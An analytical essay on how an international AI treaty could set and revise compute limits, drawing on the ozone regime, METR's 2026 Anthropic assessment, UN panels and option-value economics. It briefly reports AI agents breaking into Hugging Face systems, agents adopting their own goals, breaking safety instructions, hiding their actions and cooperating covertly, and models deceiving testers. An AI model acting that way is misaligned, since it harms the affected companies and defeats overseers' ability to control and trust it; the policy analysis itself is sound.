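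Finke would also let individual countries leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the outsider's was finished. Without such an outsider, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause at all. Among 86 agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods shorter than four months.

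Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, a country could leave but would gain almost nothing by doing so. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it left. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

### Europe's threshold

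The European Union's AI Act already sets a compute threshold. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have extra duties because the Act treats those models as a "systemic risk". Scholefield and colleagues report that the Act leaves it to the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, to revise the threshold. Officials can therefore update the number without passing a new law, as with an ozone adjustment.

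Two American thresholds, both at 10²⁶ FLOP, came with similar powers of revision. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above the threshold and let the Secretary of Commerce revise it. A California bill, SB 1047, let a state agency revise its threshold. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both thresholds disappeared for political reasons, and the power to revise them did not prevent this.

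Europe has kept its threshold, but other parts of the Act have come under pressure. In his review of European competitiveness, Mario Draghi urged the EU to focus on closing the innovation gap with the United States and China. In 2025, dozens of company leaders asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

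Late standards are a legitimate reason to delay a rule, since firms cannot comply with requirements that have not been fully explained. But neither the missing standards nor the companies' complaints were evidence that the systems had become less risky. In all three cases, the rules or their timing changed more because of politics or practical difficulty than because of new findings about danger. A treaty's drafters should probably expect the same, and a clause that lets officials update a numerical limit offers little protection against people who want to remove it.

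### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock would avoid restrictive limits for now. Under their strategy, "radical optionality", governments would spend heavily on building their ability to regulate, while imposing almost no burden on AI companies. Governments would hire experts, set up secure testing, get access to information from companies, and pass laws giving themselves flexible powers that they could use if a serious danger became clear.

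Winter and Bullock start from a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, in ways nobody can predict. Governments have a poor record of regulating technologies in advance. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 US law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Rules also tend to persist, so a bad early choice can be hard to undo. But competent institutions take years to build, and a government that waits for unmistakable danger before it starts will be too late. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should accept almost any financial cost to prepare, even for a measure with a 95% chance of wasting money.

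They oppose an international treaty banning frontier AI development, which they consider bad policy and politically unrealistic in the near future. But they accept that preparation might no longer be enough if severe risks were appearing.

This approach avoids failure to revise because it sets no binding limit that could become hard to change. It also avoids blocked discovery because nobody has to stop an experiment. It may be weaker at gathering scattered knowledge. Companies that used CFCs shared what they knew with the ozone panels because they already faced a binding cut. A government can order an AI company to hand over test results, but without a limit the company has little reason to help officials work out what a good limit would be.

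Scher and colleagues object to waiting for another reason. A government that acts only after somebody has trained a dangerous model has to control everyone who might run that model as well as everyone who might train another. By then, chips will also have spread to more places, making any limit harder to enforce. Winter and Bullock's plan therefore depends on warning signs appearing before such a model exists, and on a government willing to act on them.

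## Could an AI regime obtain the evidence it would need?

Anyone revising an AI limit would need to know how capable the newest models are, how fast they are improving and how well their safeguards work. AI companies hold most of this information. In 2026 one of them let outside researchers examine much of it, which gives some idea of what a treaty body might learn.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

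METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

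In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of about 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

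Outsiders would have struggled to see this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the data include models Anthropic had not released. A treaty body that relied on public models could therefore have missed the acceleration.

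Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other AI developers. For example, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

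Anthropic's public account had been more reassuring than its private one. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the version METR saw, in which the central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

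The number matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version alone that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

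Eleven weeks of unusually good access did not settle whether progress had doubled, because the range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above two. A treaty that changed its limit when progress reached an exact speed would have the same problem. It would do better to specify in advance what happens when the measurement is ambiguous.

### Are the questions narrow enough?

Parson's study of the ozone technology panel gives three conditions for getting useful advice from company experts: focused technical problems, experts who can check one another, and firms that gain from taking part. The panel met the first condition by asking, for instance, what could replace a CFC in a particular type of foam.

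Some questions about AI are almost as specific, such as how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given ability, or whether a particular monitoring system can catch an AI agent that is trying to avoid it. Several companies could probably answer these better together than alone. When METR added other developers' models to its analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Internal data from those other companies would help to decide between these explanations.

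But the parties to an AI treaty would also have to decide how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous to train. The ozone panel could assess CFCs one use at a time, but nobody has a complete list of what people will do with a general-purpose model. Koonin doubts that safety tests before release would be effective for much the same reason, and because the technology changes so quickly. An expert panel could measure progress well and still disagree sharply about where to set the limit.

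### Who would check the experts?

The ozone panel included both the maker of a new solvent and the electronics firm that would have to buy it. An AI panel could include rival developers, who would understand one another's claims, but their interests might not differ enough. Each would like a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself, but all might favor a lenient limit, or a strict one that keeps newcomers out.

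Companies harmed by AI failures would make a better counterweight. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Such a company knows a lot about AI and has good reason to want better controls. Banks and hospitals have similar interests, but fewer of their staff could tell whether a developer was exaggerating the difficulty of a safeguard.

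Independent evaluators have the technical knowledge, but they depend on developers for access. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in trial risk assessments, and those companies have also given it access and free use of their models. A company may refuse further access to an evaluator that embarrasses it. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic despite this dependence, but a legal right of access would be safer than relying on a company's goodwill. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full evidence.

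The METR staff also seem to have changed their minds. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find much acceleration. That makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result, although Mowshowitz thinks they should have seen it coming from the companies' public statements.

### Why would AI companies take part?

Firms that used CFCs joined the ozone panel because they faced a binding cut. AI companies face no international limit, and American policy gives them only a weak reason to expect one. A June 2026 executive order invites them to share models with federal evaluators, but it must not, by its own terms, be read as authorising compulsory licences.

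The US government has sometimes pressed harder in practice. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, so that officials could assess what it could do. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. A company in this position can release its product sooner if it helps the testers.

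However, this evidence might never reach an international panel. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but is not publishing it. Other governments cannot adopt or criticise the framework if they haven't seen it.

Competition is a bigger obstacle. Parson found that experts withheld information when a finding could make or ruin a particular company, and Anthropic's explanation for its redactions suggests that AI companies see many of their findings this way. Some of this secrecy also has a good safety reason. AI companies would undermine a compute threshold if they shared ways of training models with less computation, whereas CFC users served their treaty's purpose when they shared ways of doing without CFCs.

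An AI panel would therefore have to separate results from methods. To adjust a threshold, the parties need a rough figure for the pace of progress, not the techniques behind it. METR's assessment shows that a company may agree to publish such a figure. But governments that cannot see the evidence have to trust the people who have seen it. China, for example, might not trust an American nonprofit's reading of an American company's data.

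### The antitrust problem

Competitors who meet to discuss safety also risk breaking antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California.

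According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), plaintiffs who hope to represent paying subscribers across the country allege that the four companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of paid subscriptions. Their complaint cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs would accept each company slowing down on its own but object to the companies doing it together.

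Amodei's essay had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government could mediate talks between companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

The competitors in the ozone working groups had protection from antitrust law, and they met to work out how to comply with a limit on CFCs that governments had already set. The AI plaintiffs, by contrast, complain that competitors set the pace themselves. If a treaty or statute set the pace, the companies would not have to agree on it, and a waiver would need to cover only the exchange of test results, incident reports and similar technical information. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for an exemption or for regulation.

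Until governments act, the suit could discourage even modest cooperation. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public, in an essay and the replies to it, so a company's lawyers might reasonably worry that a private technical meeting would look worse.

### Panels without a limit to revise

Two international bodies already summarise the science of AI for governments. One, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. It reviews research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI but does not recommend policies. Its second full edition came out in February 2026.

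The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its first co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel writes an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects, and UN officials cannot review or approve its findings. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they exclude military uses of AI.

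The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It also warns that any regime that waits for proof may get clear evidence too late to act on it.

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was much more focused and covered the Hugging Face break-in. The panel concluded that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel published the brief on 21 September, within about two months of the incident, by releasing it before editing was complete.

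Like these two bodies, the ozone panels presented options without advising on policy, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). They differ in who receives their findings. Ozone experts report to governments that must review a set of binding limits and can change them by a vote. The UN panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI but have no limit to revise. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel's next annual report will go to the second, in New York in May 2027.

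A treaty could name the UN panel as its official source of advice. The panel's exclusion of military uses would then be awkward, because the same training run can produce a model for both offices and armies. Political influence over the panel might also grow once its findings had legal consequences. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and lose authority if they neglect either.

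There is some demand for a body with more power. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 twenty countries and the EU asked the UN for an AI watchdog that could verify compliance. The United States and China were not among them. Two days after that report, *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026) reported that a White House adviser had told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. But the United States and China had also opened talks with each other about AI safety, and an agreement between them would cover much of what a treaty needs.

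### How often would a panel have to report?

The ozone treaty requires an assessment at least every four years. That suits the atmosphere, where findings go out of date slowly, but AI changes much faster. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The UN panel uses another measure, the complexity of the tasks AI can complete. This complexity doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If that continues for *m* months, complexity grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/7) at the slower rate and 2^(*m*/4) at the faster one.

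| Interval | Rise in the best index score | Growth in task complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years, the longest gap the ozone treaty allows | 56 points | About 120 to 4,100 times |
| 1 year, the gap between UN panel reports | 14 points | About 3 to 8 times |
| 11 weeks, the length of METR's study | 3 points | About 1.3 to 1.5 times |

These trends may not hold for four years. Even so, an assessment every four years would be useless for setting an AI limit, and an annual one would be barely adequate. An ozone adjustment also takes about a year from proposal to legal effect, so an AI limit on the same timetable would rest on evidence about models that developers had long since replaced.

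Short studies of narrow questions can be much quicker, as METR's work and the UN panel's brief both show. Evaluators can also use developers' forecasts. Anthropic gave METR its forecasts of how a future model would perform, and a treaty could require every large developer to submit such forecasts before training. The panel could then compare the forecasts with the results to learn how far to trust each company's predictions.

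### What can weaker models show?

Under a binding limit, researchers would have to learn about dangerous models mostly by studying permitted ones. Scientists working on recombinant DNA faced a similar restriction and used weakened bacteria as stand-ins. Could a smaller AI model stand in for a larger one?

There are good reasons to think an AI regime could obtain the evidence it would need. Large and small models often share the same basic design and training methods. Developers also use scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller training runs, to predict some aspects of a larger model's performance. Many of the faults that worry researchers have already appeared. The UN panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Researchers can study those faults without training stronger models. They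 could also keep testing the many powerful models that developers had trained before an AI limit took effect.

The first objection is that a small model is a less informative stand-in than a weakened bacterium. Scientists chose how to weaken the bacterium and knew which of its other abilities remained. A small model is weaker at nearly everything, including the abilities that would make a large one dangerous. Testing a safeguard on a model that cannot understand it therefore doesn't show whether a smarter model could defeat it. The UN panel itself says it is unclear whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

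A good result with a small model is therefore less informative than a bad one. If a small model can deceive its testers, a larger model trained the same way probably can too, although some faults disappear as models improve. But a small model's failure to deceive them is weak evidence about what a larger one could do. In the polyoma test, by contrast, a negative result was the more useful one, because mice catch that virus so easily. With AI, research below the limit would more readily produce reasons to keep the limit than to raise it, even if the limit was unnecessary.

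A panel could reduce this problem by testing its own predictions. It might study models trained with 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, predict how one trained with 10²³ will behave, and check the result. If the predictions keep failing inside the permitted range, the parties should not trust them beyond it. If they succeed several times in a row, the parties have some basis for raising the limit by one step, though a new ability could still appear at the higher level.

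A better understanding of how models work would help more. Specialists trusted K-12 because they could list the abilities it would need to cause an epidemic and show that it lacked them. Researchers cannot yet do this for a large AI model. Koonin thinks this ignorance is probably temporary and wants public money for interpretability research, the study of what a model has learned and how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

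### Could inspectors find a hidden training run?

Koonin mainly argues that nobody could verify a limit on AI development. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials that inspectors can visit, count or detect from a distance. Biological weapons are harder to find but leave some traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. Training an AI model, he argues, leaves no distinctive trace. The chips are on sale, the methods are public, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Open societies would therefore obey a limit that authoritarian states could choose to ignore, he says.

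Air samples exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, but an AI regime could not detect violations this way. If a company or country hides its strongest models, outsiders may misjudge who is complying and how fast the technology is advancing.

But Koonin makes secret training sound easier than it is. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which developers could train on rented computers. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text. Training on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴, operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would let anyone run sixteen H100 chips without monitoring, but training this model on sixteen chips would take more than twelve years. Finishing in three months would take about 800.

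A satellite might not notice 800 chips, but the company renting them out would know about the customer, and a treaty could require it to report large training runs. Inspectors could also track the most advanced chips from the factory, since very few companies can make them. Because inspectors would look for hardware and customers, it would matter less that the calculations are invisible from outside. A determined government could still hide 800 chips, especially if it had bought them before tracking began, but hiding the far larger clusters that the leading companies use would be much harder.

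Koonin's objection gets stronger as training becomes more efficient, because training a model to a given level of ability then takes less hardware. Verification could therefore work for some years and then fail.

He does support narrower agreements that would ban lethal weapons without meaningful human control, AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. He suggests modeling them on international rules that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments would need much less evidence to agree on such bans, because the prohibited uses have few benefits and nobody would have to work out how capable a model may safely be. Developers would remain free to train models of any strength.

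## When is it better to limit first and revise later?

Governments may have to decide whether to allow a possibly dangerous AI system before they have enough evidence about it. They can permit it and step in if it turns out to be dangerous, or restrict it and lift the limit if it turns out to be safe. In the 1970s, economists studied a very similar choice about whether to build on wild land.

### What waiting is worth

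In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined somebody deciding whether to develop a tract of wilderness now or later. The development can't be undone, and the decision-maker doesn't yet know how much the wilderness is worth but expects to find out. Waiting lets them use that information before they commit. Arrow and Fisher called the value of waiting quasi-option value, though many economists now call it option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

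Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often replace each uncertain quantity with its average and pick the option with the best total. Henry proved that this method leads planners to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

A formula in Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows why. In simplified notation, if going ahead later is worth *A* and holding back is worth *H*, then:

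option value = E[max(*A*, *H*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*H*])

E means the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is what people can expect if they learn the truth and then pick the better option. The second is what they can expect if they have to pick using only averages. The first is never smaller, because people who learn the truth can still make the choice they would have made without it.

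Even when the option value is positive, an irreversible action can be worth taking at once if its early benefits are large enough. Arrow and Fisher accepted this, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*.

Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish two ways of learning. "Independent" learning doesn't require the risky action, as when biologists study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. In "dependent" learning, only the action itself provides the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast. This is the economists' version of blocked discovery, and Fisher and Hanemann agree that it strengthens the case for some development. How much development depends on what the company needs to do to find out, since it may learn as much from a few exploratory wells as from a whole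 oilfield. A licensed test of a single AI model above the limit would be a bit like an exploratory well.

Later economists asked how far the result extends beyond simple all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than people had generally recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

### Wildavsky and Collingridge

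The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people usually become safer by taking risks and learning from the results. *Risk and Safety*, an article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, compares two strategies, one of which is anticipation, or trying to prevent harm before it happens. To do this well, a government has to know what the harm would be, how likely it is, and what would prevent it without making things worse. The article describes these demands as "often impossibly" large.

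The alternative is resilience, which means building up general resources such as wealth, knowledge and capable organisations, and using them to recover from whatever goes wrong. The article cites an estimate that a 15% rise in income would protect a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. A limit that slows growth could therefore lead to deaths too, although these are harder to see.

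Wildavsky defended this view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. In a letter to *American Scientist* called *Trial Without Error* (1979), he denied that the accident refuted his claim that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought accidents were part of life. But the country could recover from that accident and learn from it, and learning by trial and error depends on being able to do both. Wildavsky did accept that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

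In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem for both strategies, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can control it fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong. Both sides of the AI dispute can use that advice, because technologies and laws can be hard to undo.

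### A two-period example

Suppose that using a new technology brings a benefit of 1 now and 10 later if it is safe. There is a 5% chance that it is catastrophic, in which case using it does harm of 100 and brings no benefit. Only the proportions between these numbers matter.

Governments can allow the technology now or limit it for the first period. During a limit, researchers may or may not learn whether the technology is safe. If they learn nothing, the limit ends if the rule expires by default and stays in place if the rule continues by default.

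| Choice and result | If safe (95%) | If catastrophic (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | 1 + 10 = 11 | −100 | 5.45 |
| Limit now, then learn the truth | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Limit now, learn nothing, limit lapses | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Limit now, learn nothing, limit stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Allowing the technology has an average value of 0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 100 = 5.45, so it is a good bet on average, even though it could be disastrous. Waiting may still be a better bet.

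Let *q* be the chance of learning the truth during the limit. Under expiry by default, limiting is worth 9.5*q* + 4.5(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 4.5 + 5*q*. This exceeds 5.45 when *q* is above 0.19. Under continuation by default, limiting is worth 9.5*q*, because the parties get nothing unless they learn that the technology is safe. That exceeds 5.45 only when *q* is above 0.57.

The 5 in the first formula is the option value from Fisher's equation. It is the difference between the 9.5 that someone who is sure to learn the truth can expect and the 4.5 that someone who has to choose based on averages can expect. Waiting gives up an expected 0.95, the early benefit multiplied by the 95% chance of getting it, and 0.95 divided by 5 is 0.19.

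So far the example assumes that governments act on what they learn. Members of the whaling commission did not. They kept their ban even after scientists had worked out how to calculate a safe catch. If the parties lift a continuing limit only half the time when the technology proves safe, limiting is worth at most 4.75 even if they are certain to learn the truth, so it is never the better choice. More generally, limiting first is better only if the chance of learning the truth multiplied by the chance of then lifting the limit exceeds 0.57, so a three-in-four chance of each is not quite enough.

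An expiring limit can fail in the opposite way, by lapsing after the parties discover a danger. If they renew it only half the time in that case, the required chance of learning doubles from 0.19 to 0.38.

Wildavsky would object that the example leaves out what people learn from use. Suppose that, whenever use begins, it has a 50% chance of giving a timely warning if the technology is dangerous, and that governments then stop it at no net gain or loss. The average loss from catastrophe falls from 5 to 2.5, and allowing the technology now is worth 7.95. Letting an uninformed limit lapse is worth 7 instead of 4.5, so the threshold under expiry by default is 0.95 ÷ 2.5 = 0.38. Under continuation by default, it is 7.95 ÷ 9.5 = 0.84. Resilience that halved the damage would have the same effect. If the chance of a timely warning were above 81%, allowing the technology now would be better than limiting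 it under either default.

For Collingridge, such a warning would matter only if governments could still stop the technology after receiving it. He expected stopping it to get harder as more people came to depend on it.

### Which inputs are disputed for AI?

There is no record of similar cases from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The example is very sensitive to that chance, as the table shows. Each row changes only one assumption from the original example.

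| Assumption changed | Value of allowing now | *q* needed, expiry by default | *q* needed, continuation by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.45 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 1% chance of catastrophe | 9.89 | 0.99 | Almost 1 |
| 2% chance of catastrophe | 8.78 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 10% chance of catastrophe | −0.10 | 0.09 | None |
| Early use worth 3 | 7.35 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Warning in time half the time | 7.95 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

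Two people who agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 10%. They would also disagree about what should happen to the limit if nothing more is learned. It should lapse if the risk is below about 9%, because using the technology in ignorance is then worth more than never using it, and stay in place if the risk is higher.

The size of the loss is just as uncertain. Human extinction might be far worse than ten times the benefits of AI. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, a risk of only 1% would be enough to lower both thresholds to about 0.1. People who expect AI to cure diseases soon would raise the early benefit instead, which means waiting would give up more.

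The chance of learning something useful while a limit is in force depends on its default, because expiring and continuing limits need different evidence. An expiring limit is worthwhile only if researchers discover a real danger, since it would have lapsed anyway if the technology were safe. For a continuing limit to be worthwhile, they must be able to show that a safe technology is safe. Researchers can use small AI models to reveal dangers more easily than to rule them out. Suppose they have a 40% chance of detecting a real danger and a 10% chance of confirming real safety. An expiring limit is then worth 6.5, which is better than allowing the technology now, but a continuing one is worth only 0.95.

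This favors letting limits on moderate risks expire by default, as long as governments will renew them when the evidence points to danger. It also assumes that the evidence is accurate and that the limit works. If developers in other countries ignored the limit, the danger would remain, and the countries that obeyed would lose the early benefit.

### Dickinson: laws that entrench guesses

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, would instead let innovation proceed until it demonstrably causes harm. He argues that general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts can already deal with most new technologies, and warns that laws aimed at one technology "ossify guesses into rules and punish deviation".

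One of his examples is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s that makes it illegal to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. Once computers were everywhere, prosecutors could plausibly apply that phrase to an employee who checked personal email at work against company rules. Federal courts disagreed about what it meant until 2021, when the Supreme Court narrowed it by six votes to three in a case about a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons. Dickinson generally trusts courts to adapt the law, and a court did eventually fix this one, but it took decades.

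He also explains that agencies struggle to change rules because they must first complete cost-benefit studies, environmental assessments and internal reviews, then prepare for lawsuits. Their lawyers may rewrite a proposal to suit the judges they expect to face. A revision clause in an AI agreement could run into the same obstacles when each country tried to put a new limit into effect.

In the example, this argument is about the chance that governments lift a limit after learning that the technology is safe. Dickinson has good reason to think that chance could be low. Thierer's blog post *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) cites a Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. Some of those regulations may still be right, so the figure doesn't measure how often agencies ignore new evidence. But even when researchers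 are certain to learn the truth, a continuing limit needs more than a 57% chance of being lifted, and US regulators' record gives little reason to expect that.

The argument is weaker against a limit that expires unless renewed, because supporters have to persuade governments to renew it, while opponents don't have to do anything for it to end. Politicians might still renew it out of habit or fear, and if they always did, it would in practice work like a limit with no expiry date.

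Dickinson's alternative, to wait for harm and let the law respond, means allowing the technology now. It works well if the first harms are small enough to correct, as they are in many of his examples, such as websites that trick people into subscriptions. If the first clear harm is the catastrophe, it may be too late for a court to remedy it. The threat of liability could still make developers more careful beforehand and so lower the 5%. But that threat is weaker when the potential damages far exceed what a company owns, because it can't pay more than it has.

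The slowness Dickinson describes also hurts governments that wait. If agencies take years to make a rule, a government that starts only after the first warning may finish too late. He describes a choice between regulating without enough facts and doing nothing, which is close to Collingridge's dilemma. His evidence that laws are hard to change is partly a reason to prepare a limit early, provided that it expires automatically.

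### Depp: does any government know enough?

In his law-and-economics critique of AI regulation, Depp makes the broader claim that government can't regulate AI effectively at all. He writes that people should consider this before deciding whether Congress or the states should regulate it. He argues that neither level of government has the knowledge to decide what AI should become, and he doubts that either has the right incentives. According to a milder summary from his employer, the Committee for Justice, he doesn't want AI to exist in a "regulatory vacuum" and prefers rules that leave room for experiments.

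No government knows the numbers in the example, and neither do the people who want to allow the technology. The case for allowing it and the case for limiting it both depend on those numbers, so not knowing them doesn't by itself favor either choice. Allowing now is worth 5.45 if the risk is 5%, and slightly less than nothing if it is 10%. Anyone who is confident that allowing is right on average has implicitly judged that the risk is below about 10%, or that the loss would be smaller than the example assumes.

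Depp's argument is stronger on learning. He holds that uncertainty about innovation is permanent, which would put *q* near zero. Option value comes entirely from learning, so without learning there is none. An expiring limit would then only forgo the early benefit, and a continuing one would forgo the later benefit as well.

Dickinson's example of alcohol research shows how slow learning can be. Researchers have studied alcohol for at least a century with comparatively good data and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people. A limit on drinking meant to last until they settled the question would have lasted a very long time.

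However, AI regulators would have to answer narrower questions than what AI should become, such as whether a certain type of model hides dangerous abilities from its testers. In 1977 nobody could have known how the young biotechnology industry would develop, but the specialists at Falmouth could judge whether the K-12 laboratory strain might cause an epidemic. For AI, it is still unclear how much researchers can learn about the dangers of stronger models without building them.

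### Toner: safety and dynamism

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts much of the critics' case but also takes the dangers seriously. Her essay *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) uses Postrel's contrast between dynamism and stasis. It also appeared in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, as "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI".

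Toner finds that some ideas in the AI safety community are stasist, such as the 2023 push to make companies get a licence before training advanced models, and the belief that it would be safer to have only one or two leading AI projects. In August 2023 she helped to run two workshops on how licensing might work. The conclusion was that it was not feasible, at least at the time.

But she also thinks that advanced AI itself threatens the open future Postrel wants. People could use AI to seize power, AI systems could take over, or people could gradually lose the ability to direct their own lives. Toner wouldn't count a lively economy run by AI as dynamism if people were dead or powerless. She therefore wants to prevent catastrophe without giving anyone too much power. She admits she has no full solution, but sees promise in company transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside auditors,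 and technologies that help defend people against other technologies. She also values open models, which anybody can download and study, though she would add some precautions before developers release the most advanced ones.

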